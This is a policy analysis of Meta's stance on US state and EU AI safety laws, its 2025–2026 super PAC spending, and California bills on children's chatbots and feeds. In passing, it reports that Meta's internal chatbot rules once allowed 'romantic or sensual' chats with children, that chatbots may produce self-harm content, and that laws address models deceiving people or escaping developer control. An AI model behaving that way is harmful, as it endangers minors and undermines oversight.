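Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same revenue and computing thresholds as the other two laws, and the law firm Akerman lists Meta among the dozen or so companies it probably covers. A covered company must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. From 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether the company has followed its framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the audit requirement the first of its kind in any state.

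An audit like this is no harder for a developer that publishes weights. The auditor compares what the company promised with what it did, and a company that can't recall its models shouldn't promise to. The developer has to open its records to an outsider and risk a bad report, but so do Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two companies endorsed SB 315 anyway, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work*, while NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. NYU Stern also reports that New York dropped a similar audit requirement from RAISE after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

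Meta's position on SB 315 is unclear. The Illinois law comes closest to isolating the burden explanation, that Meta has a general dislike of legal duties, because Meta could not have blamed the difficulty of controlling released weights if it had attacked the audit. That explanation would look much weaker if Meta had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in endorsing the bill. The same reasoning would apply to any position Meta took on SB 813 and AB 1405, two California bills on outside assessment of AI.

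### Meta's refusal to sign the EU code

Meta was much more direct in Europe. On 18 July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that it would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, adding that the code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that he also complained that the code created legal uncertainties for developers, and that Meta had already accused the European Commission's work in this area of stifling innovation.

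Meta still had to obey the Act. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* explains that developers who don't sign the code must demonstrate compliance in other ways and may face closer scrutiny. This weakens Kaplan's point about uncertainty, because signing would have given Meta a known method of compliance, while refusing meant it had to persuade regulators that some other method was good enough. His complaint about scope is stronger. If a code requires more than the law does, a company that signs accepts duties its competitors can avoid, and regulators may come to treat those duties as normal.

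Neither objection is about open weights. In the remarks that the press quoted, Kaplan spoke for "model developers" in general. Meta could fairly have complained that the AI Act offered little relief to the most capable open models. The Act's partial exemption for open-source models does not cover those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that much computing. Smaller Llama models may not have qualified either, because the exemption requires a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model, and Meta's licence restricts its largest competitors.

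Ten weeks later, Meta called SB 53 a positive step, even though it is more demanding than the EU regime in some respects. Politico noted that SB 53 makes companies publish their safety protocols, while the EU lets them send the protocols privately to regulators, and that SB 53 requires reports of deceptive behaviour by models, while the EU does not.

The difference in Meta's tone is easier to explain by legal exposure. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. On Meta's 2025 revenue, that would be about $6 billion, or six thousand times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. Meta could also decline the European code, but not SB 53, which Newsom had already signed into law. Complaining about SB 53 at that point would have achieved little and would have annoyed the legislators who would write the next bill.

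### The patchwork argument

In his 2024 letter against SB 1047, Rob Sherman warned that the bill would fragment regulation, a result that opponents of state AI laws often call a "patchwork". If fifty states adopt different definitions, tests and deadlines, a company that offers one model nationwide has to satisfy all of them, and the strictest state in effect decides for everyone. DWT expects the federal government to make a constitutional version of this argument against New York, claiming that the state would be dictating how developers manage their models elsewhere.

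The argument is strongest when a state can forbid a release, particularly of open weights, since Meta can't publish one version for New York and another for Texas. It is much weaker against the laws that states actually adopted. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that RAISE copies many passages of SB 53, including key definitions, and that both laws let the state accept a federal standard in place of its own. Crowell & Moring describes the three state laws as essentially a national framework. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that industry lobbyists themselves urged Illinois lawmakers to help build a "de facto" national standard on the New York and California model.

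The remaining differences mostly add requirements instead of creating conflicts. Suppose a company determines on Monday morning that one of its models has caused a serious incident, but nobody is in imminent danger. New York requires a report by Thursday morning and California allows about two weeks, so the company can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states by Thursday morning, with some extra paperwork. Likewise, an audit for Illinois doesn't stop a company from obeying New York's law. None of the main duties in these three laws requires something that another of the three prohibits.

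The state laws could still diverge. RAISE creates a state office that can add transparency requirements by regulation, and Illinois has already gone further than the laws it followed by requiring audits. Phillips-Robins and Singer also limit their claim to frontier safety and acknowledge fears of a patchwork in other areas, including algorithmic discrimination and child safety. Meta has more at stake in those areas than a company that only sells access to models. It could therefore reasonably worry about fragmented AI law and still have a weak case against SB 53.

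A company can also want uniform rules without wanting few rules. Congress could replace the state laws with a federal version of SB 53 or with almost nothing. Both would end the patchwork, but only the second would remove the burden. Sherman's warning is compatible with either. Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, the most of any technology company. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that the biggest spenders lobby on many subjects, including privacy, taxes and content moderation, so the total doesn't show what Meta wanted from Congress on state AI laws.

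Sgro sounded comfortable with state regulation when commenting on SB 53. But Wolffe's *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money* reported that Meta launched a super PAC in the same month to oppose what it considered overreach by the states. These positions are compatible, since a company can accept one modest law and still try to prevent the next, but they suggest that Meta's acceptance of SB 53 didn't reflect a general change in its view of state regulation.

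### What a softer position can prove

Meta's response to SB 53 is what the belief and complement explanations predicted, since the company relented once a bill no longer threatened open weights. But SB 53 also exposed Meta to much less financial risk than SB 1047, which mattered just as much. Meta might have had to pay damages under SB 1047 for a disaster that cost $500 million or more, whereas it risked a $1 million fine under SB 53 for breaking a rule. Any company that weighs the burden of a law against that of a public fight would have softened too, whether or not it published models.

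The episode is evidence against the simplest version of the burden explanation, that Meta fights every legal duty regardless of size. A more realistic version, that Meta resists duties that could be expensive and accepts cheap ones, is consistent with the episode and also explains the refusal in Europe. The European case isn't conclusive, because Kaplan's statement was short and some of the measures he disliked may have been harder to apply to released weights. Still, he could have defended open models and chose to talk about legal uncertainty instead.

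It is harder still to tell whether Meta acted out of belief or for commercial advantage. Meta didn't back SB 53 early, as it might have if it mainly wanted to weaken companies that sell access to models. The law imposes costs on OpenAI and Anthropic and is, if anything, easier on developers who can't see how people use their models. But the costs were too small to hurt either rival, and Meta had to pay them too. By then Zuckerberg had also warned that Meta might not open every model, and a company that expected to keep some of its best models closed had less to gain from rules that favoured open weights.

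## Meta's super PACs, 2025 to 2026

On 24 September 2025, five days before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Meta gave $45 million to a new committee for electing state politicians who favour the technology industry. That year it also gave $20 million to a committee that works only in California. The New York Times called this Meta's biggest election investment to date, according to The Daily Beast. Meta's choice of candidates may be better evidence of what it wants from the states than its praise for SB 53, which required no spending.

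### Two donations and four committees

Meta launched its California super PAC first, in August 2025. The committee's name, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, abbreviates to "META California", and Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, leads it. Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC* reported that the committee would support state candidates with tech-friendly policies, especially those who wanted loose AI regulation. In early 2026, Freeman wrote in Newsmax, citing Politico's reading of the filings, that it would back candidates from either party and had not ruled out the race for governor.

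The American Technology Excellence Project followed in September and could work in any state. Brian Baker, a longtime Republican operative, runs it with Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*. Meta said at the time that it could not yet name the first states where the group would work.

The other two committees are offshoots: Forge the Future Project, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats. Both existed by November 2025 but had no money until the new year. ProPublica's *California*, a page of data from committees' tax filings, shows that the national committee made two payments of $2 million on 17 February 2026 and contributed about $6 million to other committees in all. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow* each record income of $2.75 million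 between January and March. Their combined income of $5.5 million is close to the national committee's total contributions, so the party committees were almost certainly spending money that Meta had given to the national one.

| Committee | Led by | Money received | Returned to Meta in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | Brian Rice of Meta | $20 million from Meta in 2025 | $3 million |
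| American Technology Excellence Project | Brian Baker and Hilltop Public Solutions | $45 million from Meta in 2025 | $22 million |
| Forge the Future Project | Khaki Brownlow, treasurer | $2.75 million by March 2026 | No refund reported |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Nhi Pham, treasurer | $2.75 million by March 2026 | No refund reported |

The $65 million is the sum of the first two donations, and adding the party committees' money would count that money twice. Press reports were often imprecise about which committee or state the money was for. The Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026) described Forge the Future as backed by $45 million, the amount its parent committee had received. Freeman described the whole $65 million as aimed at California, though only $20 million was reserved for that state.

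By the end of 2025, Meta's committees had spent about 1% of their $65 million. The national committee had spent just over $329,000, mostly on polling, consultants and lawyers, and the California committee had $19.7 million of its $20 million left. A Meta spokesperson said at the time that the company might add to both funds as the campaign went on but had not decided.

### State or congressional races?

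In February 2026, Common Dreams summarized a New York Times report as saying that the two party committees would try to influence congressional races in Illinois and Texas. This contradicts the committees' own filings, which give their purpose as supporting or opposing candidates for state and local office. Both are "527 organizations", named after a section of the tax code, and report to the Internal Revenue Service. ProPublica's database of such groups leaves out committees that the Federal Election Commission regulates, including those that campaign for seats in Congress.

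Spending records match the filings. The Texas Tribune examined state and congressional races and found that Meta's committee had spent its money on state-level primaries. Seven Texas candidates for Congress had received more than $2.8 million from AI-linked groups, but all of it came from committees in the Leading the Future network or from allies of Public First Action, which Anthropic funds. These were much bigger operations, and NDTV Profit puts their midterm spending at no less than $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First. The amount of AI money going into congressional races may explain why reporters assumed that Meta's was going there too.

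### Texas

Forge the Future began advertising on Friday 20 February, three days after the national committee's two payments and less than two weeks before the Republican primary. Waltens's *Meta-Backed PAC Pumps Over $1.2 Million Into Texas Republican Primaries* uses the committee's state filing to break down its spending by candidate. The committee spent about $495,000 supporting Kelly Hancock, a state senator running for comptroller, the official who manages the state's finances. It spent $194,000 on Trent Ashby, $174,000 on David Cook and $152,000 on Brett Ligon, all candidates for the state Senate. It also backed eight members of the state House, with sums from just under $9,000 for Janie Lopez to nearly $38,000 each for Cole Hefner and Cody Harris. FP1 Strategies, a Virginia firm, handled nearly all of the digital advertising, mail and phone calls.

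Hancock lost the one race in which the committee spent very heavily. Ten of the other 11 candidates won their nominations, and the last was waiting for a special election in May, according to *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* (Lee, 2026). Eight of those 11 already held their seats, and sitting legislators usually win primaries, so the results don't show how many votes the advertising changed.

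A payment of $9,000 or even $38,000 to help an incumbent is probably meant to show the legislator that Meta is a friend, rather than to decide the election. That could be useful in 2027, when the legislature meets and takes up data centers, on which the leaders of both chambers have promised hearings. Tiffany Muller, who heads End Citizens United, a campaign finance group aligned with the Democrats, told Lee that money allows companies to buy favourable treatment and discourages officeholders from opposing them. She also thinks outside spending can be very effective in state legislative races, particularly in small media markets, where advertising has more effect.

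### Illinois

Making Our Tomorrow backed four Democrats for the Illinois House in the primary of 17 March 2026. The day before the vote, Capitol Fax's *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (2026) put its spending at $561,000, including $230,000 for Paul Kendrick in the 12th District and $172,000 for Adam Braun. The remaining $159,000 went to the races of Aja Kearney and Jaime Andrade, the only incumbent of the four.

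Kendrick won and the other three lost. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* called it a "dismal showing" and put the cost at about $750,000. The committee's tax filing lists total spending of $694,332 through the end of March, so the higher figure may be the budget for the four races. The betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel funded another committee that also supported all three of Meta's losing candidates. That committee won seven of its ten races, so voters don't seem to have rejected candidates simply because a company's money was behind them.

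These open disputes concerned Meta's business as much as AI. Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, a stock-news summary, lists the proposals the winners would face: a social media tax, a two-year halt to data center incentives, and limits on the algorithms that choose what minors see. It does not mention SB 315, the state's frontier safety bill.

### California

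The California committee's best-known beneficiary was Xavier Becerra, a Democrat running for governor. The committee spent about $1.2 million to support him, according to The Daily Beast. Most of this seems to have been a single payment of $950,000. The campaign of his rival Tom Steyer publicized the payment because Meta announced layoffs a few hours later. Becerra advanced to the general election against the Republican Steve Hilton. A committee sponsored by labour and community health groups raised far more for him than Meta's committee spent, about $14 million from its largest donors, according to lists from the state's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC (2026).

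KQED reported that most of the candidates Silicon Valley donors supported in California's primaries lost, although tech-backed super PACs had some notable victories.

The committee also gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond measure to pay for affordable housing and homes for veterans. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the campaign $500,000. No organized opposition raised enough money to appear on the regulator's lists, so the donations carried little risk for the three companies. They probably bought goodwill among the housing groups and builders' unions that support the measure, and among the Democrats who listen to those groups and unions.

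Meta spends some of its California money indirectly, through groups that also have other donors. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) mentions another super PAC for state legislative races, backed by Google and Meta. The FPPC's lists name the two companies as the top donors to California Leads, which gave $100,000 to help David Penaloza, an Assembly candidate from the 68th District. Meta is also a top donor to the California Medical Association's election committee, which gave $75,000 to the same effort and $100,000 to help Sara Deen in the 66th District. Doctors and employers have their own reasons to support a candidate, so these payments are poor evidence of what Meta thinks of either one.

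| State | Candidates Meta's committee backed | Spending traced to candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 12 Republicans | About $1.2 million | Hancock lost; ten of the other 11 won nominations in March |
| Illinois | 4 Democrats | About $0.7 million | One nomination |
| California | Xavier Becerra, for governor | About $1.2 million | Reached the general election |

These sums come to about $3.1 million, or 5% of the $65 million Meta had put in, though they don't cover every race. The Daily Beast reports that the committees also supported members of both parties in other primaries, particularly in states weighing AI laws or a halt to data center construction. But state campaigns are cheap enough that $65 million would have covered more than 370 of them at the average of $173,000 that Forge the Future spent on each of its three Texas Senate candidates.

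Money can also have an effect without being spent. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told The Texas Tribune that politicians who expect an industry to spend on future elections will probably listen to it and may fear angering it. He was talking about Congress, but the point applies at least as well to a state representative whose whole campaign might cost less than a single Meta mailing to a larger district.

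### The refunds, and the November elections

The national committee then refunded Meta $22 million, almost half of the original donation, in two payments in July and August 2026. The California committee returned $3 million in August, 15% of what Meta had given it. The New York Times found the payments, and The Daily Beast reports that a Meta spokesperson called them part of "adjustments" and would not explain further.

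Shortage of cash is an unlikely reason, since $25 million was very little compared with the company's capital spending that year. The election calendar is a better one, because most primaries were over by August, and in districts that one party dominates, the primary decides who takes the seat. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, points out that Leading the Future and Public First also largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. But Meta must have known the primary dates when it gave the money, and a committee that had finished with 2026 could have kept its funds for 2028.

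Meta may also have decided that its support was becoming a handicap. Voters had turned against the industry by then, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after his own employees protested. The refunds fit this explanation, but they would also fit a decision to spend the money on lobbying instead. It is more informative that Meta withdrew a much smaller share from its California committee than from the committee that could work anywhere. California legislators were considering more than 50 bills to regulate AI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

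The November elections went badly for technology donors. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and NDTV Profit counts dozens of Democrats who won after campaigning against the industry. In Texas, Democrats won the governorship with Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a pause on new data center projects. Republicans kept the legislature, according to HotNews.ro's *„Noapte îngrozitoare” pentru „titanii din Silicon Valley, care își sapă buncăre*, so most of the nominees Meta had helped in March probably took their seats. Hinojosa, whom Meta did not help elect, will be able to veto their bills.

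Meta suffered less than donors who had backed mainly Republicans, because its money in Illinois and California went to Democrats. Still, Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* reported that some people inside the company were asking whether its political outreach had done more harm than good. Their doubts were less about the committees in state races than about Dina Powell McCormick, who had spent the year courting the Trump administration for Meta. After the election she said that a company has to be bipartisan. Meta's committees had been bipartisan nationally, but in each state they backed only the party that controlled the legislature, which meant Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Illinois and California.

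### Stated aims and advertisements

Rachel Holland, a Meta spokesperson, told Axios that the national committee aimed to promote and defend American technology companies, argue for progress in AI, and put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. Rice said Meta would support candidates who "embrace AI development" and defend American leadership in technology, but neither Rice nor Holland mentioned open models.

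Meta gives more detail on its web page about political engagement, where it says the two main committees will support state candidates who share its "policy priorities". It describes those priorities under seven headings, including privacy, young users, competition and AI. On AI, Meta says it is investing hundreds of billions of dollars and wants "pro-innovation regulation". That passage doesn't mention releasing weights or the concentration of power, which Zuckerberg treats in his essays as the greatest danger from AI. Meta describes only the internet as open on the page, in a paragraph about the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

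The third aim, parental control, has little to do with frontier models. Meta wants states to make app stores check users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Apple and Google, which run the main stores, would then have to do work that legislators might otherwise demand of Instagram.

The advertisements are less useful as evidence. Forge the Future's advert for Hancock mentioned neither AI nor data centers and praised his efforts to keep taxes low and improve education. The Texas Tribune found that most adverts by other AI groups in congressional races also left out AI, at a time when polls showed that a majority of voters were sceptical of it. Even a committee that cared only about open weights would have talked about taxes if that won votes in a Republican primary, so the adverts' omission of open models reveals little about their backers' priorities. Electoral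 tactics don't explain the same omission from Holland's three aims or the web page, where Meta was describing its priorities to reporters, investors and legislators and had no reason to hide a popular cause.

### Did Meta pick candidates by their votes on safety bills?

There is little sign that it did. Three of the four Illinois candidates were not in the legislature, so they had no votes to judge. Becerra was not in California's legislature when it passed SB 1047 and SB 53, and Steyer's campaign complained that Becerra struggled to explain what he would do about AI. The complaint came from a rival, but it would be a strange one to make about a candidate with a known position on frontier safety.

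The eight Texas House members did have records. They belonged to the legislature that passed a broad AI law in 2025. The law prohibits certain uses of AI, such as making sexual images of children, encouraging self-harm and discriminating illegally, but it doesn't require developers of the largest models to publish safety plans or report incidents. Meta supported these members, so its committee evidently didn't treat a vote for some AI regulation as disqualifying.

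The committees also do not appear to have attacked anybody for supporting a safety bill. The spending that Waltens and IPM Newsroom describe all supported candidates. By contrast, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores was running for Congress, as was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. A committee for state races could not have opposed either of them without changing its purpose, so Meta may have held back partly because it lacked targets.

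A company might back new candidates because it wants to change how a legislature votes, and Meta's staff may have asked these candidates about safety bills in private. Companies and unions often send candidates questionnaires before endorsing anyone. If Meta did so, the answers would be much better evidence than the list of names.

### The case for the spending and the case against it

Meta's case starts with the fact that states are making the laws. Holland said state legislators had introduced 1,100 technology proposals in 2025 alone, many of which Meta considered badly written, and that the proposals could hurt the United States in its competition with China. Rice repeated the patchwork argument. With Congress stalled, a company that wants to influence AI policy has to deal with the states, and elections are a lawful way to do that.

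Meta could also point out that it is far from the biggest spender in these contests. The California Teachers Association gave more than $60 million to the campaign for a single ballot measure on taxes in November. In the Assembly race where California Leads supported Penaloza with $100,000, his opponent Jessie Lopez had the support of a union-sponsored committee that raised nearly $2.5 million from its ten largest donors. Meta was also fairly open about its role by the standards of the field. It included its own name in the California committee's name, and Forge the Future's name in its Texas filing is "Forge the Future Project with Meta". But voters could not have learned from an advert's message about low taxes why Meta cared who became comptroller.

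Critics mostly object to what Meta would get for the money. Sean McMorris of Common Cause California, a government-transparency non-profit, expects industries to spend heavily in the state now because its AI regulation is still new and they can shape it to their advantage. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI told Lee that technology companies aim to stop any limit because laws are hard to reverse once passed. Steyer for Governor's *Meta this morning announced another round of layoffs* put the charge more bluntly, calling Becerra Meta's "best bet to protect their profits". Steyer, a billionaire, was running against Becerra, so his campaign was not a neutral judge.

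Steinhauser's claim goes further than the evidence. Meta had accepted SB 53, and its third aim requires new laws, though these would apply to app stores. McMorris's claim is easier to defend because he says only that companies want rules that suit them. Meta says much the same on its web page. It promises that it makes no contribution in the expectation of getting something back, but it also lists a candidate's agreement with its "business interests" among its reasons for giving.

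It's also uncertain how much influence the money bought. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks AI committees mostly elect people who already agree with them rather than trying to convert opponents. If he is right, Meta's committees may have changed few votes on any bill. Vandewalker's point about fear would still hold, because legislators who received no money from Meta can see what it spent on others. The refunds and Hancock's defeat will have weakened that effect.

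### What Meta's choice of targets fits

The evidence that Meta set up its committees to hurt rival AI companies is mixed. The headline of Nguyen (2025), *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, presents them that way, which would fit the complement explanation. Meta also set up its own committees when it could have joined Leading the Future, whose supporters include OpenAI's president. But Meta shares a California committee with Google, which keeps its best models closed, and it gave to the same housing campaign as OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the candidates Meta backed is known for wanting tougher duties on paid models or special treatment for open ones.

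The burden explanation fits Meta's spending better. In Illinois, Meta spent on primaries for a chamber that would consider taxing social media and limiting its algorithms. It also concentrated on California, the state with the most ambitious AI legislation. A company with the same apps and only closed models could have made both choices for the same reasons.

The burden explanation fits Texas less well. Meta has data center campuses there and is planning a $10 billion one near El Paso, so it needs land, electricity and permission to build. Getting these is partly a matter of avoiding limits, as the burden explanation says, but it is also ordinary business with a government that can help or hinder a large investment. The same is true of the data center incentives in Illinois, which Meta could lose. Dislike of legal duties therefore explains only part of the committees' purpose. They supported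 people who might be useful to a company with social networks, data centers and AI models, and the release of weights was at most a small part of the reason.

None of this shows that Zuckerberg's belief in open models is insincere. The newer state laws threatened open models less than SB 1047 had, so someone who cared deeply about openness might have seen no need to campaign for it. But the $65 million then needs another explanation, because Meta had already won most of its argument with the states over open weights when its committees started spending.

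## Bills on children's chatbots, app stores and data centers

Some state bills regulate things Meta runs itself, such as the chatbots in Instagram and WhatsApp, the feeds that carry its ads, and its data centers. Whether Meta publishes model weights has almost no effect on how these bills apply to it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), for example, applies to whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. A start-up that builds a companion service with Llama has to comply for that service. Meta has to comply for the chatbots on its own apps, and would have to even if it had never published a model. If Meta fought bills like this as hard as it fought SB 1047, protecting open models could not be its only reason for opposing state AI laws.

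| California bill | Outcome | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | Companies that run companion chatbots |
| AB 1064 | Vetoed October 2025 | Companies that develop companion chatbots or offer them to children |
| AB 1043 | Signed 2025 | App stores and makers of operating systems, which supply users' ages, and app makers, which must ask for them |
| SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Companies that run companion chatbots |
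| AB 1709 | Signed September 2026 | Social media platforms |

### SB 243 and AB 1064

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, most video game characters and simple smart speakers. A general-purpose assistant can still qualify. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill with the same definition, gives ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples.

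Under SB 243, a company must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. It must publish and follow a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. It must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. Starting in July 2027, it must report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a fault that injured 10,000 users once each could cost the company $10 million, ten times the maximum fine under SB 53.

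AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went much further. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual exchanges. Because the standard was based on capability, and persistent users can eventually get most language models to produce harmful responses, a company that took every sensible precaution might still have had to exclude everyone under 18.

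Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 and, hours later, vetoed AB 1064. He supported AB 1064's aim but thought its restrictions were so broad that they might lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of companion chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

### What the trade groups said, and what Meta said

In *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association and four other trade groups requested a veto, arguing that the bill's definition might cover nearly every chatbot. Part of the definition was asking unprompted "emotion-based" questions, a term the bill left undefined, and the groups thought that even a bot checking whether a user needed anything might count. They also argued that teenagers have a constitutional right to receive information.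 They expected developers to impose intrusive age checks on everyone or keep their chatbots out of California, because children can lie about their age.

The letter's argument about definitions was reasonable, and Newsom's veto rested on a similar worry. The letter's economic argument was much weaker. The groups estimated that AB 1064 could cost California between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue, assuming the state might miss the main economic gains from AI. A limit on companion chatbots for children would hardly have caused the state to miss those gains. The groups did not complain about open models in the letter.

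Several groups accepted SB 243 after its author, Senator Steve Padilla, weakened it. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that late amendments removed outside audits and added exemptions, and that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, then withdrew its support. The head of the Chamber of Progress called the amended bill "practical, targeted, and workable". TechNet still had concerns, and a coalition of start-ups led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator wanted Newsom to veto both bills.

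Meta did not sign CCIA's letter and said very little in public. Its spokesperson Rachel Holland would not comment on whether the company opposed any of the bills then before Newsom, according to ArcaMax. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) reports that Meta spent nearly $5 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025, compared with about $3 million for Google. Both companies' spending jumped in the second half of the year, and both listed AB 1064 among the bills they worked on.

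Those filings don't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill. Meta is unlikely to have lobbied for AB 1064, but it could have asked for amendments without trying to defeat the bill. The bill reached the governor's desk, although Bauer-Kahan said social media companies had kept it from getting there by spending over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. The Daily Journal found that figure hard to verify.

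### Meta's chatbot rules and the August 2025 timing

On 14 August 2025, while the legislature was still considering both bills, Reuters published an investigation of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules, more than 200 pages long, allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carried the Reuters story. They did prohibit describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

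Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It had removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, so the passages are unlikely to have been one employee's mistake.

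The next day Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, ordered Meta to preserve its records for a congressional investigation. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he objected that Meta had made retractions "only after this alarming content came to light". Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that public anger over chatbots, including Meta's, helped her bill pass with votes from both parties.

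Meta announced its California super PAC in the same month, and its national one in September, while Newsom was deciding on the chatbot bills. When it started each committee, Meta had an immediate reason to worry about state rules for its own products, and none of those rules concerned releasing model weights.

The timing doesn't show that the Reuters story caused Meta to create the committees. A political operation costing tens of millions of dollars usually takes more than a couple of weeks to plan, and California had been considering strict AI bills since 2024. The California committee spent almost nothing in 2025, so it can't have changed the votes on AB 1064 through advertising. Legislators may have thought about future spending when they voted, but none has publicly said so.

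### Adam's Law

Newsom promised in his veto message to work on a new bill for 2026. OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on children's chatbots, then dropped it after other advocates argued that the legislature should handle the subject. Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, drew on the measure's framework. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Its supporters named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

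The law replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with much heavier ones. Companies must determine users' ages by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) lists default settings that only a parent can change, including limits of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, no push notifications, and no memory of earlier conversations. Some exceptions apply from age 16. Companies must also assess risks before offering a new or substantially changed chatbot, and independent auditors will check that they comply.

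The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter that CCIA also signed, opposed the March version of the bill unless legislators amended it. The groups said nobody could reliably judge what would cause severe emotional harm to a "reasonable child", because the bill covered every age up to 17. They warned that each missed notice would be a separate violation, and that companies had spent millions of dollars on audits under European law. They also objected to letting the attorney general share audit reports with researchers and advocacy groups. Legislators kept the audits but addressed much of the last objection. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the attorney general can obtain a report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

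In an August letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it "strongly supports" the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) also named Pinterest as a supporter, but not Meta. OpenAI had helped design the framework behind the law, and after the Raine lawsuit it had a strong reason to be seen protecting teenagers, so its support isn't good evidence that the law is cheap to comply with.

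Meta already had some of the required features. In October 2025 it announced parental controls that included daily time limits, chat summaries and restrictions on which chatbots teenagers could use, according to the committee analysis. But the law may cost Meta more than it costs a company that relies on subscriptions. The June version prohibited using data about a child to target adverts, and a two-hour limit matters more to a company whose advertising revenue depends on how long people use its products. Meta therefore had a plausible commercial reason to oppose SB 1119, but there is no public sign that it campaigned against the bill.

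### The feed law, which Meta did criticise

Newsom signed AB 1709 on the same day. It bars social media platforms from giving users under 16 "addictive" features such as autoplay and feeds of recommended posts. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* reports fines of up to $25,000 per affected minor for negligent violations and $50,000 for knowing ones. A negligent violation that affected 40,000 minors could therefore cost $1 billion.

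Meta objected here in its own name, through its spokesperson Jim Cullinan. He said that "a tailored experience" was an important part of what made Facebook and Instagram valuable to teenagers, and that Meta also used personalization to give them content suited to their age (CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*). His argument about age has some merit, because a chronological feed doesn't filter out unsuitable material, but a platform could do that filtering without ranking posts by what keeps each teenager watching.

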